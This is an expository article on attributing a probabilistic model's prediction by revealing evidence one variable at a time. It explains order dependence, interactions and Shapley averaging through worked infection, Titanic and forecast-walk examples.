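# Attributing a probabilistic model's prediction by revealing evidence one variable at a time: order dependence and Shapley values

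## Probabilistic models, evidence and the graph behind them

A probabilistic model takes observations and returns a probability for something unobserved, such as the probability that a patient has an infection, given an exposure and two test results. Attribution divides the credit for that probability among the observations. Sequential-conditioning attribution reveals the observations one at a time and credits each with the change in the prediction at its step. These credits depend on the order, and the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, removes that dependence by averaging them over all orders. The argument requires only a little probability theory, mostly about when one variable carries information about another.

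### Joint distributions, conditioning and the attribution problem

This example has four yes-or-no variables. $C$ is whether a patient had contact with a known case, $Y$ is whether the patient has the infection, and $A$ and $B$ are whether each of two tests came back positive. $C$ is the cause, and $Y$ is the target, meaning the variable whose probability needs explaining. The numbers below are arbitrary and keep the arithmetic short.

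| Variable | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Contact $C$ | 0.2 |
| Infection $Y$ | 0.3 after contact, 0.05 without |
| Test $A$ positive | 0.9 with infection, 0.1 without |
| Test $B$ positive | 0.8 with infection, 0.2 without |

A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values. Here there are 16 combinations, and their probabilities add up to one. The chance that a patient had contact, has the infection and tests positive twice is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0432. The probabilities of all the combinations in which the patient has the infection add up to 0.10. This is the prior probability, the prediction before any evidence about the patient comes in.

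Conditioning is how evidence enters. Strike out every combination that disagrees with the evidence, then rescale the rest so that they again add up to one. Suppose the patient had contact and both tests are positive. Two combinations survive, one with infection (0.0432) and one without (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0028), so the posterior probability, the prediction after the evidence, is

$$P(Y=1\mid C=1,A=1,B=1)=\frac{0.0432}{0.0432+0.0028}\approx 0.939.$$

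The prediction has moved from 0.10 to about 0.94, and the attribution problem is to give each of the three observations a share of that movement. For inputs $X_1,\dots,X_n$ with observed values $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the shares $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ should satisfy

$$\phi_1+\dots+\phi_n = P(Y=1\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)-P(Y=1).$$

This fixes only the total, so any $n$ numbers with the right sum satisfy it. Conditioning does not determine how to divide the total either, because it uses all the evidence at once and returns a single number.

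*An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an explanation a clinician might want. A doctor enters an injured patient's findings into a model for coagulopathy, a disorder in which blood doesn't clot properly. The model predicts that this patient is 8.7 times more likely to develop it than an average trauma patient. The explanation lists the findings that raised the predicted risk, including blood in the chest, a high-energy injury and a very low coma score, and those that lowered it, such as a scan showing no fluid in the abdomen.

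### Bayesian networks and the local Markov property

A full table of the joint distribution soon becomes impossible to store. With 64 two-valued variables, the example in *Bayesian Networks and Proof-Nets* (2026), it has $2^{64}$ entries. A Bayesian network replaces the table with two things: a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are the variables, and a conditional distribution for each variable given its parents, which are the nodes with arrows pointing straight into it. The joint distribution is the product

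$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i\mid \mathrm{Pa}(X_i)),$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(X_i)$ stands for the parents of $X_i$. In the medical example an arrow runs from $C$ to $Y$ and one from $Y$ to each test, which gives $P(C)\,P(Y\mid C)\,P(A\mid Y)\,P(B\mid Y)$. Seven numbers specify the whole distribution, the seven in the table above. An unrestricted joint distribution over four such variables needs fifteen.

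To see where the saving comes from, start with the chain rule, which holds for any joint distribution at all:

$$P(C,Y,A,B)=P(C)\,P(Y\mid C)\,P(A\mid C,Y)\,P(B\mid C,Y,A).$$

The chain rule works in any sequence of the variables. Chapelle, Falissard and Sedki (2026), in *A goodness of fit approach to select the optimal visit sequence*, write out all six versions for three variables, and all six give the same joint distribution. They warn that if each conditional distribution is fitted separately from data, different sequences can give different joint models. Attribution by conditioning requires a single coherent joint model. Four variables have 24 sequences. In the one used here, every variable comes after its parents, which makes it a topological order of the graph. The example has two such orders, because only $A$ and $B$ can swap places.

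Call the variables that one can reach from $X_i$ by following arrows its descendants, and write $\mathrm{ND}(X_i)$ for all the others except $X_i$ itself. The local Markov property is the assumption that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents:

$$X_i \perp \mathrm{ND}(X_i)\mid \mathrm{Pa}(X_i).$$

Once the values of $X_i$'s parents are known, learning the value of any other non-descendant does not change the probabilities of $X_i$. In a topological order, a variable comes after all its parents and before all its descendants, so each factor of the chain rule reduces to the probability of a variable given its parents. For example, $P(A\mid C,Y)$ becomes $P(A\mid Y)$, and $P(B\mid C,Y,A)$ becomes $P(B\mid Y)$. The joint distribution is the product of these reduced factors.

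The property implies no independence for the infection itself, because the only non-descendant of $Y$ is its own parent $C$. It also does not justify ignoring contact once the test results are known. With both tests positive, the probability of infection is 0.80 for a patient whose contact history is missing and 0.94 for one who had contact.

### When one variable carries information about another

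Evidence about parent variables rarely arrives before evidence about their children. A doctor, for example, sees test results and has to infer the disease that caused them. To determine whether two variables are informative about each other given any set of known variables, one follows the paths between them in the graph, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks how the arrows meet at each node along the way. They can meet in three patterns.

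In a chain such as $C\to Y\to A$, information passes through the middle variable. Contact $C$ raises the chance of a positive test $A$ from 0.18 to 0.34, but among patients who have the infection $Y$, the chance is 0.9 with or without contact. Infection status screens off contact from the test, which means that once infection status is known, contact gives no further information about the test result.

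A common cause, such as $A\leftarrow Y\to B$, behaves the same way. The tests don't influence each other, but a positive $A$ raises the chance of a positive $B$ from 0.26 to 0.50 because it makes infection more likely. Given the infection status $Y$, the two tests are independent.

The reverse happens with a common effect, where two independent causes become dependent once the effect is known. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Diabetes and breakfast both raise the reading, and in the paper's model they are independent, so what the patient ate is evidence about diabetes only once the reading is known. The model sets glucose at 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate, plus 40 for diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have the disease. With a reading of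 140, the probability of diabetes is about 93% for a patient who ate the average 60 units, but about 2% for one who ate 100, because a breakfast that large nearly accounts for the reading by itself. Learning a descendant of the common effect, such as a rough note of the reading in the patient's file, can also make the causes dependent.

These patterns combine into a rule for whole graphs, d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). A set $Z$ of known variables blocks a path in either of two cases:

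- the path has a chain or a common cause whose middle node is in $Z$;
- the path has a common effect, and neither that node nor any of its descendants is in $Z$.

$Z$ d-separates two variables when it blocks every path between them. Verma and Pearl (2013) proved this rule sound in *Causal Networks*, which dates from 1988. For a Bayesian network, soundness means that variables d-separated by $Z$ are independent given $Z$ in the distribution the network represents. Geiger and Pearl (2013) showed in a companion paper, *On the Logic of Causal Models*, that no other criterion extracts more independencies from the graph.

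D-separation guarantees independence, but variables joined by an open path can also be independent. If test $A$ came back positive equally often with and without infection, the arrow from $Y$ to $A$ would still be in the graph but would carry no information. Martin and Haufe use the standard term "faithful" for a graph in which every independence in the distribution corresponds to a d-separation. A graph can therefore show that a variable is redundant given others, but how much a variable matters depends on the probabilities.

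A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Given the values of all of these, the rest of the network provides no further information about the variable. The blanket includes the other parents because they share an effect with the variable. For example, breakfast belongs to the blanket of diabetes although no arrow joins them. In the infection example, the blanket of $Y$ contains every other variable, while the blanket of test $A$ contains only $Y$.

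De Silva, Lapkovskis and colleagues (2026), in *An Uncertainty-Aware Resilience Micro-Agent for Causal Observability in the Computing Continuum*, use this to diagnose faults on very small computers by leaving everything outside the blanket out of the calculation. In general, that shortcut is safe only when the whole blanket has been observed. For example, if nobody recorded whether the patient had contact with a case, an outbreak at the patient's workplace, otherwise redundant, becomes informative about the infection.

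### What the arrows mean

In the medical example the arrows run from causes to effects, and Verma and Pearl introduce them that way, but their proof doesn't require the arrows to be causal. It relies on general axioms of independence and applies to a graph built from any ordering of the variables. The construction goes through the variables in order and gives each one enough of the earlier variables as parents that, given those parents, it is independent of the remaining earlier ones.

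If we put the tests first, in the order $A$, $B$, $Y$, $C$, the resulting graph has an arrow from $A$ to $B$, arrows from both tests to the infection, and an arrow from the infection to contact. A test result does not cause an infection, and an infection does not cause an earlier contact, but the network still represents exactly the same joint distribution and returns the same 0.94. It is just clumsier, because it needs nine numbers instead of seven.

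Reversing only the arrow between $C$ and $Y$ gives a graph that implies exactly the same independencies as the original. Graphs related in this way are Markov equivalent. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) states that the role of the graph in an ordinary Bayesian network is strictly to specify conditional independencies, and that a modeller may choose freely among equivalent graphs. But equivalent graphs can have different topological orders. Here, contact comes first in one graph and infection in the other. The joint distribution favours neither order, so preferring one because causes precede effects requires knowledge from outside the distribution.

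That knowledge concerns what would happen if someone intervened. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, favours an account in which causality concerns only how an external manipulation would affect a system. Conditioning instead gives the prediction after an observation, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that this can differ greatly from the effect of an intervention. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, so a higher dose can predict a longer headache even where aspirin shortens headaches. That prediction is correct, but it would be a bad reason to withhold the aspirin.

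### Three scales for the same prediction

So far we have expressed every prediction as a probability $p$. We can also express it as a log-probability, $\ln p$, or as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Here is how the prediction in the infection example changes on each of the three scales.

| Scale | Prior | Posterior | Movement |
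|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.100 | 0.939 | +0.839 |
| Log-probability | −2.303 | −0.063 | +2.240 |
| Log-odds | −2.197 | +2.736 | +4.933 |

Log-odds treat an event and its opposite alike. The log-odds of being free of infection move by −4.933, the same distance downwards. Log-probability lacks this symmetry, and for "no infection" its movement is −2.694. Log-odds also fit Bayes' theorem neatly, because the posterior log-odds are the prior log-odds plus one further term:

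$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid e)}{P(Y=0\mid e)}=\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}+\ln\frac{P(e\mid Y=1)}{P(e\mid Y=0)}.$$

The last term is the weight of evidence. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the amount by which to update the prior log-odds given the evidence $e$. The patient's three findings together are about 139 times more likely with the infection than without it, and $\ln 139 \approx 4.93$, the value in the table.

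*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) argues for the log-odds scale because it separates the prior from the evidence. It also cites psychological work in which people's stated confidence is proportional to log-odds, which is some reason to think people find the scale natural. A doctor deciding whether to treat still needs the probability, though. Log-odds are also infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes the usual fix, which is to replace $p$ with $(pN+1)/(N+K)$ for a classifier with $N$ training cases and $K$ classes.

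A prediction moves in the same direction on all three scales, but which of two changes is larger can depend on the scale. Going from 50% to 51% and from 98% to 99% are equal steps in probability. In log-odds, the second step is almost eighteen times as large as the first, and in log-probability it is about half as large.

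## Revealing evidence one variable at a time

Sequential-conditioning attribution needs a value function $v(S)$, a rule that gives the prediction for someone who knows only the variables in the set $S$. For a probabilistic model the natural choice is

$$v(S)=P(Y=1\mid x_S),$$

where $x_S$ stands for the observed values of those variables. If $S$ is empty this is the prior, and if $S$ contains every input it is the posterior.

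### The procedure

1. Choose an order $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ of the inputs.
2. Start from $v(\varnothing)$, the prediction without evidence.
3. Condition on the observed value of the next variable, along with everything already revealed, and compute the new prediction.
4. Credit that variable with the new prediction minus the previous one. This is its step contribution.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no evidence remains.

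In the infection example, revealing the inputs in the order contact, test $A$, test $B$ raises the probability of infection from 0.10 to 0.300, then to 0.794, then to 0.939. Contact therefore contributes 0.200, test $A$ contributes 0.494 and test $B$ contributes 0.145. The three inputs have six possible orders, and the step contributions for each are below.

| Order | Contact $C$ | Test $A$ | Test $B$ |
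|---|---|---|---|
| $C, A, B$ | 0.200 | 0.494 | 0.145 |
| $C, B, A$ | 0.200 | 0.308 | 0.332 |
| $A, C, B$ | 0.294 | 0.400 | 0.145 |
| $A, B, C$ | 0.139 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| $B, C, A$ | 0.324 | 0.308 | 0.208 |
| $B, A, C$ | 0.139 | 0.492 | 0.208 |

Every row adds up to 0.839, the whole movement of the prediction, apart from rounding in the last digit. To see why, write out the sum for any order:

$$\big[v(\{\pi_1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\big[v(\{\pi_1,\pi_2\})-v(\{\pi_1\})\big]+\dots+\big[v(\{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n\})-v(\{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{n-1}\})\big].$$

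Each intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave $v(\{1,\dots,n\})-v(\varnothing)$, the posterior minus the prior.

This argument uses no probability theory. It would still work if the intermediate values of $v$ were random numbers, so the fact that the shares add up is no evidence that they are sensible.

The values within each column vary from row to row. Contact's contribution ranges from 0.139 to 0.324. Depending on the row, either test can make the second-largest contribution, with the other making the smallest or the largest. These differences come from interactions between the variables. A variable's step depends only on which variables came before it, not on their order, so contact gets 0.139 whenever it comes last, whichever test came first.

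### Why every order ends at the same posterior

The cancelling sum relies on all orders ending at the same prediction, which they do for a coherent model with fixed evidence. Conditioning leaves the same combinations of values whichever finding comes first. Rescaling along the way multiplies the probabilities of all remaining combinations by the same factor, so their proportions don't change.

This assumes that all the evidence belongs to one model from the start. Tešić and Hahn (2019), in *Sequential diagnostic reasoning with independent causes*, examine what happens when it doesn't. In their example, rain and a lawn sprinkler are independent causes, each with a probability of 0.15, and either can wet both the lawn and the wall of the house. The lawn gets wet with probability 0.99 if both causes are present and 0.7 if only one is. For the wall, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. Neither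 gets wet without a cause.

When all four variables are in one model, the probability of rain comes out at about 0.64 whether the lawn or the wall is observed first. Suppose instead that a person learns about the wet lawn, updates the probabilities of rain and sprinkler, and only then finds out that walls can get wet too. They might use the two updated probabilities as priors in a new model in which the wall is the only evidence. This shortcut gives 0.83 for rain if the lawn comes first and 0.76 if the wall comes first.

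Each update in the shortcut is correct by itself, but the shortcut loses the dependence between the causes. Once we know the lawn is wet, learning that it rained makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on, and two separate priors can't represent this dependence in the next model. Tešić and Hahn note that the shortcut is safe when the causes are mutually exclusive and cover all the possibilities, since a single variable can then represent them.

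People don't reliably follow either calculation. Tešić and Hahn gave 271 participants versions of this problem, and the answers clustered around 50% and around numbers from the question. A rule that always answers 50% fitted the data better than either the full model or the shortcut. Conditioning in one model leads to a fixed endpoint, but someone revising beliefs by hand may not reach it.

### Earlier explanations of Bayesian networks

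Researchers have long asked which findings mattered most to a Bayesian network's result. Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, put this question under "explanation of reasoning", which covers how a system arrived at its result. Some early programs avoided choosing an order in which to reveal the findings.

INSITE removes one finding from the complete evidence and measures how far the posterior moves. BANTER, as Kyrimi and colleagues describe it, enters each finding alone and compares the result with the prior. On the probability scale, INSITE therefore measures a variable's step when it is revealed last, and BANTER measures its step when it is revealed first. In the infection example, the last-place steps are 0.139 for contact, 0.308 for test $A$ and 0.145 for test $B$, which add up to 0.592. The first-place steps are 0.200, 0.400 and 0.208, which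 add up to 0.808. Both sums are less than the full 0.839.

Removing one finding at a time can also miss evidence completely. If a laboratory enters the same positive result twice, deleting either copy changes nothing, so both copies score zero even if that result is the whole reason for the diagnosis. INSITE can handle this case by removing several findings together, but the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of findings. Kyrimi and colleagues remove only one finding at a time in their own method because they want a quick explanation for emergency medicine and accept that it may be incomplete. They warn that BANTER's shortcut can also mislead because it ignores the rest of the evidence.

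David Madigan and colleagues came closest to the sequential procedure. *Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks* (Almond, Madigan and Mosurski, 1997) used weights of evidence. Kyrimi and colleagues report that Madigan's method computes these weights as the user enters each finding, so that they depend on the order of entry.

There is some evidence that explanations of this kind help. Suermondt and Cooper (1993), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, gave ten anaesthesia cases to six residents and seven medical students. All of them could consult a network of 37 variables, and for half of the cases they could also ask INSITE to explain the network's conclusions. New wrong diagnoses appeared seven times without explanations and once with them. The study was small, and the researchers had picked cases on which the network was right, so it can't show whether the explanations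 would help a doctor catch a network's mistakes. INSITE also displays chains of reasoning through the network, so the benefit may not come from its ranking of findings.

### Break Down and a boy on the Titanic

Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*, extended the step-by-step procedure to machine learning models in general and called it Break Down. They choose the order greedily. One version starts with nothing revealed and, at each step, reveals the variable that moves the prediction furthest from its starting point. They argue that the resulting explanations are easier to interpret than averages over many orders.

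Putting large contributions first for readability is reasonable, but a very small difference can determine the order. In the infection example, the greedy rule starts with test $A$, which takes the probability to 0.50. Adding test $B$ next would take it to 0.800, and adding contact would take it to 0.794, so the rule picks $B$. $B$ then receives 0.300 and contact receives 0.139. If contact had gone second instead, it would have received 0.294 and $B$ only 0.145.

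In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) showed how much the explanations from two orders can differ. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex and ticket class. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 0.964 chance of survival. Both explanations start from the average prediction, which was about 0.41 when calculated back from the step contributions.

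| Step | One order | Prediction | Another order | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.41 | | 0.41 |
| 1 | Male: −0.19 | 0.22 | Male: −0.19 | 0.22 |
| 2 | Second class: −0.07 | 0.15 | Age two: +0.27 | 0.48 |
| 3 | Age two: +0.81 | 0.96 | Second class: +0.48 | 0.96 |

Depending on the order, the boy's ticket class either slightly lowers his chances or nearly doubles them from 0.48, and his age contributes either 0.81 or 0.27. Sex contributes −0.19 in both explanations only because both reveal it first. Gosiewska and Biecek propose revealing age and class together in one step, which contributes 0.535. The total is about 0.556, which leaves roughly +0.02 for being male.

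The formulas in both papers use conditioning, defining each intermediate prediction as the model's expected output given the values revealed so far. But Staniak and Biecek estimate that expectation by writing the revealed values into every row of the data set and averaging the model's predictions for the altered rows. The package that accompanies the later paper does the same. Its manual, *Model Agnostic Instance Level Variable Attributions* (2023) by Biecek, Gosiewska and colleagues, calls the method "Sequential Variable Conditioning", but the source code of the function *Model Agnostic Sequential Variable attributions* overwrites whole columns with the observed values, so it uses a marginal value function.

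In the Titanic example, the software turns every passenger into a two-year-old boy and leaves each one's ticket as it was, so the average reflects the mix of classes among all passengers, adults included. Gosiewska and Biecek interpret the +0.48 for second class by saying that most children travelled in third class, so a child in second class was better off. That explanation would make sense if the software had used only the classes in which children travelled.

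The infection example shows that the difference can be large. If we reveal a positive test $A$ first and condition on it, the probability is 0.50. If we instead treat the posterior formula as a black box and set $A$ to positive for every patient in the population, the average probability is only 0.32, because contact and test $B$ keep their overall population frequencies. Both calculations reach 0.939 once all the variables are revealed, and in both the steps add up to the total change in probability.

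### Drawing the orders at random

One response to this disagreement is to stop defending a single order and draw several:

1. Draw $K$ orders at random, each order being equally likely.
2. Run the procedure on every one of them.
3. For each variable, report the mean of its $K$ steps and their spread.

The means add up exactly to the whole change, even for a small $K$, because the steps in each run add up to it. As $K$ grows, each mean approaches its variable's Shapley value.

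Gosiewska and Biecek did this for the boy on the Titanic with 100 random orders. They plotted the full range of each variable's contributions and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the values. Three inputs have only six possible orders, so each was drawn about 17 times on average, and listing all six would have given the exact answer. ModelOriented, the project that publishes the software, later changed it to make the drawn orders unique, according to its release notes.

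Sampling random orders makes more sense when a model has more inputs. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter on the same method, uses a Titanic model with seven inputs, which can be revealed in 5,040 orders. It explains the prediction for Henry, a 47-year-old man in first class whose ticket cost 25 pounds and whose predicted chance of survival is 0.246. The results below are for three of his seven inputs, over 25 random orders.

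| Input | Minimum | First quartile | Mean | Third quartile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 0.121 | 0.123 | 0.159 | 0.185 | 0.232 |
| Age 47 | −0.149 | −0.081 | −0.060 | −0.023 | −0.005 |
| Fare 25 | −0.032 | −0.012 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.070 |

First class raises Henry's prediction in every order drawn, and his age always lowers it. The fare lowers the prediction by 3 percentage points in some orders and raises it by 7 in others. Its mean effect is close to zero, but the fare still matters, because an irrelevant input would have no effect in any order.

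Gosiewska and Biecek call this spread the uncertainty of the explanation. The word needs some care, because the model, the data and the passenger are all fixed, and the only thing that varies is the order. Drawing more orders estimates the spread better but doesn't make it go away. What does shrink is the sampling error of the mean. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a variable's steps, the standard error of its mean over $K$ independent draws is

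$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

With 10,000 draws in the infection example, the mean step for contact would be very close to 0.216, but individual steps would still range from 0.139 to 0.324. Reporting only the standard error could therefore make contact's contribution look far more definite than it is.

Averaging over orders is also optional. *Graph-based causal variance decompositions* (2026) argues that different scientifically chosen orders can define different quantities worth estimating. The paper divides up the variance of an outcome rather than a single prediction, but the same point applies to predictions. If a doctor took the contact history before ordering any tests, revealing the findings in the order $C, A, B$ measures how much each one added when it arrived, which is different from how much it matters overall.

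### Walks between forecast runs

Banks face the same problem when they compare forecasts. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe the systems that American banks use to project credit losses for regulators and for their accounts. Between one run and the next, the loan portfolio, the economic scenario, the models, the business assumptions and the managers' adjustments may all change. Analysts commonly explain the difference with a "walk", in which they start from the old inputs, replace them one at a time with the new ones, rerun the system after each replacement and attribute the resulting change in the forecast to that input.

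The intermediate forecasts cancel as before, so the variables' contributions add up to the whole difference in any order, but each variable's share depends on the order. Suppose a forecast loss is the loan balance times the default rate, and the balance rises from 100 to 120 million dollars while the rate rises from 2% to 3%. The forecast goes from 2.0 to 3.6 million. If the analyst updates the balance first, it accounts for 0.4 million of the increase and the default rate for 1.2 million. If the analyst updates the default rate first, the balance accounts for 0.6 million and the default rate for 1.0 million.

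A walk doesn't require probabilities or conditioning. The analyst starts from last year's inputs and substitutes new values, whereas Break Down starts from an average over a data set. Mei and Lin point out that every mixture of old and new inputs has to run and make economic sense, and a new model may need data fields that the old portfolio file lacks. They suggest treating such inputs as a single block. A Bayesian network doesn't have this difficulty, because in a coherent probabilistic model one can condition on any subset of the evidence, provided that the evidence as a whole has a probability above zero.

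### The order of revealing and the position of a token

In methods for text and time series, order refers to the sequence of elements in the input, rather than the sequence in which variables are revealed. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) measures how a prediction changes when the input's tokens are reordered. In one example, a model uses a patient's sequence of tests and medications to predict whether they will stay in hospital for at least three days. For one patient, the model predicts a shorter stay, but shuffling the entries often changes the prediction to three days or more.

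In OrdShap's toy example, someone draws items from a pile, and a hat is worth 3 if it comes after a bag and nothing otherwise. The sequence is three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves, which are worthless without a left one. All the hats come before the bag, so the total is zero, and ordinary Shapley values give every item zero as well. If the bag had come first, the hats would have been worth 9 in total. OrdShap detects this effect of position because it reorders the items. It gives each item one score for its presence, averaged over positions, and another for how its contribution changes as it moves later in the sequence.

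Sequential-conditioning attribution does not change the input. An explainer can reveal the last word of a sentence first, but the word stays at the end of the sentence. One can distinguish the order of revealing from the order of the tokens by checking the final prediction, since only changing the token order can affect it.

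## Why a variable's share depends on when it is revealed

The six orders of the infection example showed that a variable's step depends on which variables came before it, but not on their sequence. If a variable $i$ comes directly after the set $S$, its step contribution is

$$\Delta_i(S)=v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S).$$

A variable has at most $2^{n-1}$ different steps, because each of the other $n-1$ variables is either in $S$ or not. Contact has four: 0.200 when nothing else is known, 0.294 after test $A$, 0.324 after test $B$ and 0.139 after both. Seven inputs can be revealed in 5,040 orders, but each input has at most 64 different steps.

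### Swapping two neighbours

Take an order in which $i$ and $j$ come directly after $S$, and swap them. Every other variable keeps the same set of predecessors, so only the steps of $i$ and $j$ can change. If $i$ goes ahead of $j$, its step is $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. If it goes behind $j$, its step is $v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{j\})$. The difference is the interaction of $i$ and $j$ after $S$:

$$\delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S).$$

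The formula is symmetric in $i$ and $j$, so the same rule holds for both variables. If the interaction is positive, each contributes more when it is revealed after the other, and if it is negative, each contributes less. Their two contributions always add up to $v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S)$, so swapping their order only moves credit from one to the other.

Gevaert and Saeys (2024) call this quantity a discrete derivative in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*. They point out that two variables can be additive by themselves and still interact once a third is present. In the infection example, the third variable reverses the sign.

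| Pair | Interaction, third variable unknown | Interaction, third variable known |
|---|---|---|
| Tests $A$ and $B$ | +0.092 | −0.187 |
| Contact $C$ and test $A$ | +0.094 | −0.185 |
| Contact $C$ and test $B$ | +0.124 | −0.155 |

If contact has not been revealed, test $A$ contributes 0.400 when it is revealed before test $B$ and 0.492 when it is revealed after. Once contact is known, $A$ contributes 0.494 before $B$ and only 0.308 after. So the two tests reinforce each other only when contact is unknown.

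The order does not affect the shares exactly when $\delta_{ij}(S)=0$ for every pair $i,j$ and every set $S$ that contains neither of them. This condition is sufficient because repeatedly swapping neighbouring variables can turn any order into any other, and under the condition no swap changes any share. It is also necessary, because if some $\delta_{ij}(S)$ is not zero, revealing $S$, then $i$, then $j$, then the rest gives different shares from the same order with $i$ and $j$ swapped.

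When the condition holds, each variable adds a fixed amount $a_i$ whatever is already known, so $v(S)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}a_i$. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) uses the game-theoretic term "inessential game" for this case. The paper computes a residual for each variable, which is zero exactly when the variable adds the same amount after every set of others.

One of their examples shows why an average over orders can't replace such a check. A model scores applicants by $g+d-2gd$ and admits those who score above zero, where $g$ is −1 for men and 1 for women, and $d$ is 1 or −1 depending on the department. In the department with $d=1$, a woman scores 0 and is rejected, while a man scores 2 and is admitted. Suppose both inputs average zero and we fill in unknown inputs from their overall distribution. The woman's gender then contributes +1 if it is revealed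 before the department and −1 if it is revealed after. The average over the two orders is zero, even though her gender decided the outcome.

Interactions can also arise when the model is just a weighted sum of its inputs. Kumar and colleagues consider the model $x_1+3x_2$, whose inputs are correlated and each have mean zero and variance one. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and both observed values are 1. Learning $x_1=1$ first raises the expected value of $x_2$ from 0 to 0.5, so $x_1$ contributes $1+3(0.5)=2.5$. If $x_2$ is already known, the expected value of $x_1$ is already 0.5, so learning $x_1=1$ contributes only 0.5. The interaction comes from conditioning on correlated inputs and would disappear if they were uncorrelated.

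### Redundancy and synergy

In two extreme cases, the prior probability of $Y$ is 0.5 and the evidence determines $Y$ with certainty.

When $X_1$ and $X_2$ are exact copies of $Y$ and both are observed to be 1, the variable revealed first raises the probability that $Y=1$ from 0.5 to 1. It therefore contributes 0.5, and the second variable contributes nothing. The interaction is $1-1-1+0.5=-0.5$, which is negative because the two variables are fully redundant.

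In the other case, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and $Y$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. We observe $X_1=1$ and $X_2=0$. Revealing either flip alone leaves the probability that $Y=1$ at 0.5, so the flip revealed second gets credit for the whole increase of 0.5. The interaction is $1-0.5-0.5+0.5=+0.5$. This is synergy, which means that the variables together give information about $Y$ that neither gives alone.

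Removing one finding at a time misses the influence of the copies, as it did with the laboratory result entered twice, and entering each finding alone, as BANTER does, misses the influence of the coin flips. Averaging over the two orders gives every variable 0.25 in both cases, so we can't tell from the averages whether either variable would have been enough by itself.

### How the scale creates interactions

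This example uses the two tests from the infection example, without the contact history, and raises the prior probability of infection to 0.5. The tests are independent given infection status. A positive test $A$ is 9 times as likely with the infection as without it (0.9 against 0.1), and a positive test $B$ is 4 times as likely (0.8 against 0.2). A positive result raises the probability of infection to 0.9 for test $A$ alone, 0.8 for test $B$ alone, and $36/37\approx0.973$ when both are positive.

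| | Probability, if first | Probability, if second | Log-odds, in either position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test $A$ | 0.400 | 0.173 | 2.197 |
| Test $B$ | 0.300 | 0.073 | 1.386 |

On the probability scale, each test contributes much less when it is revealed second, because the other test has already raised the probability most of the way to 1. In log-odds, each test contributes the same amount in either order.

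The proof takes one application of Bayes' theorem. If $x_S$ is already known, learning $x_i$ changes the log-odds of $Y$ by the weight of evidence of $x_i$ given $x_S$:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid x_S,x_i)}{P(Y=0\mid x_S,x_i)}-\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid x_S)}{P(Y=0\mid x_S)}=\ln\frac{P(x_i\mid x_S,Y=1)}{P(x_i\mid x_S,Y=0)}.$$

If the findings are independent given $Y=1$ and given $Y=0$, then $x_S$ drops out of both the numerator and the denominator on the right. This leaves $\ln\frac{P(x_i\mid Y=1)}{P(x_i\mid Y=0)}$, which is the same for every $S$.

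Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper written during the Second World War, uses this property to keep a running score. In his example, a man has died, and the theory is that he died of heart failure. He died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Turing supposes that these facts are 8/3, 12/5 and 10 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, and that they are independent in either case. The factors multiply to 64. In decibans, a logarithmic unit in which 10 stands for a factor of ten, the facts score 4.3, 3.8 and 10, which add up to 18.1 in any order.

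The original infection example, with its prior of 0.10, meets the same conditions because contact, test $A$ and test $B$ are independent given infection status. In log-odds, they contribute 1.350, 2.197 and 1.386 in all six orders. Every interaction in the earlier table therefore comes from converting log-odds into probabilities.

The conversion also explains the change of sign. A given step in log-odds changes the probability most when it is centred on a probability of 0.5. At a prior of 0.10, a positive test brings the probability closer to 0.5, so the next finding moves it further than it would have alone. After contact, the probability starts at 0.30 and a positive test $A$ takes it past 0.5 to 0.79, so $B$ moves it less than it would have alone.

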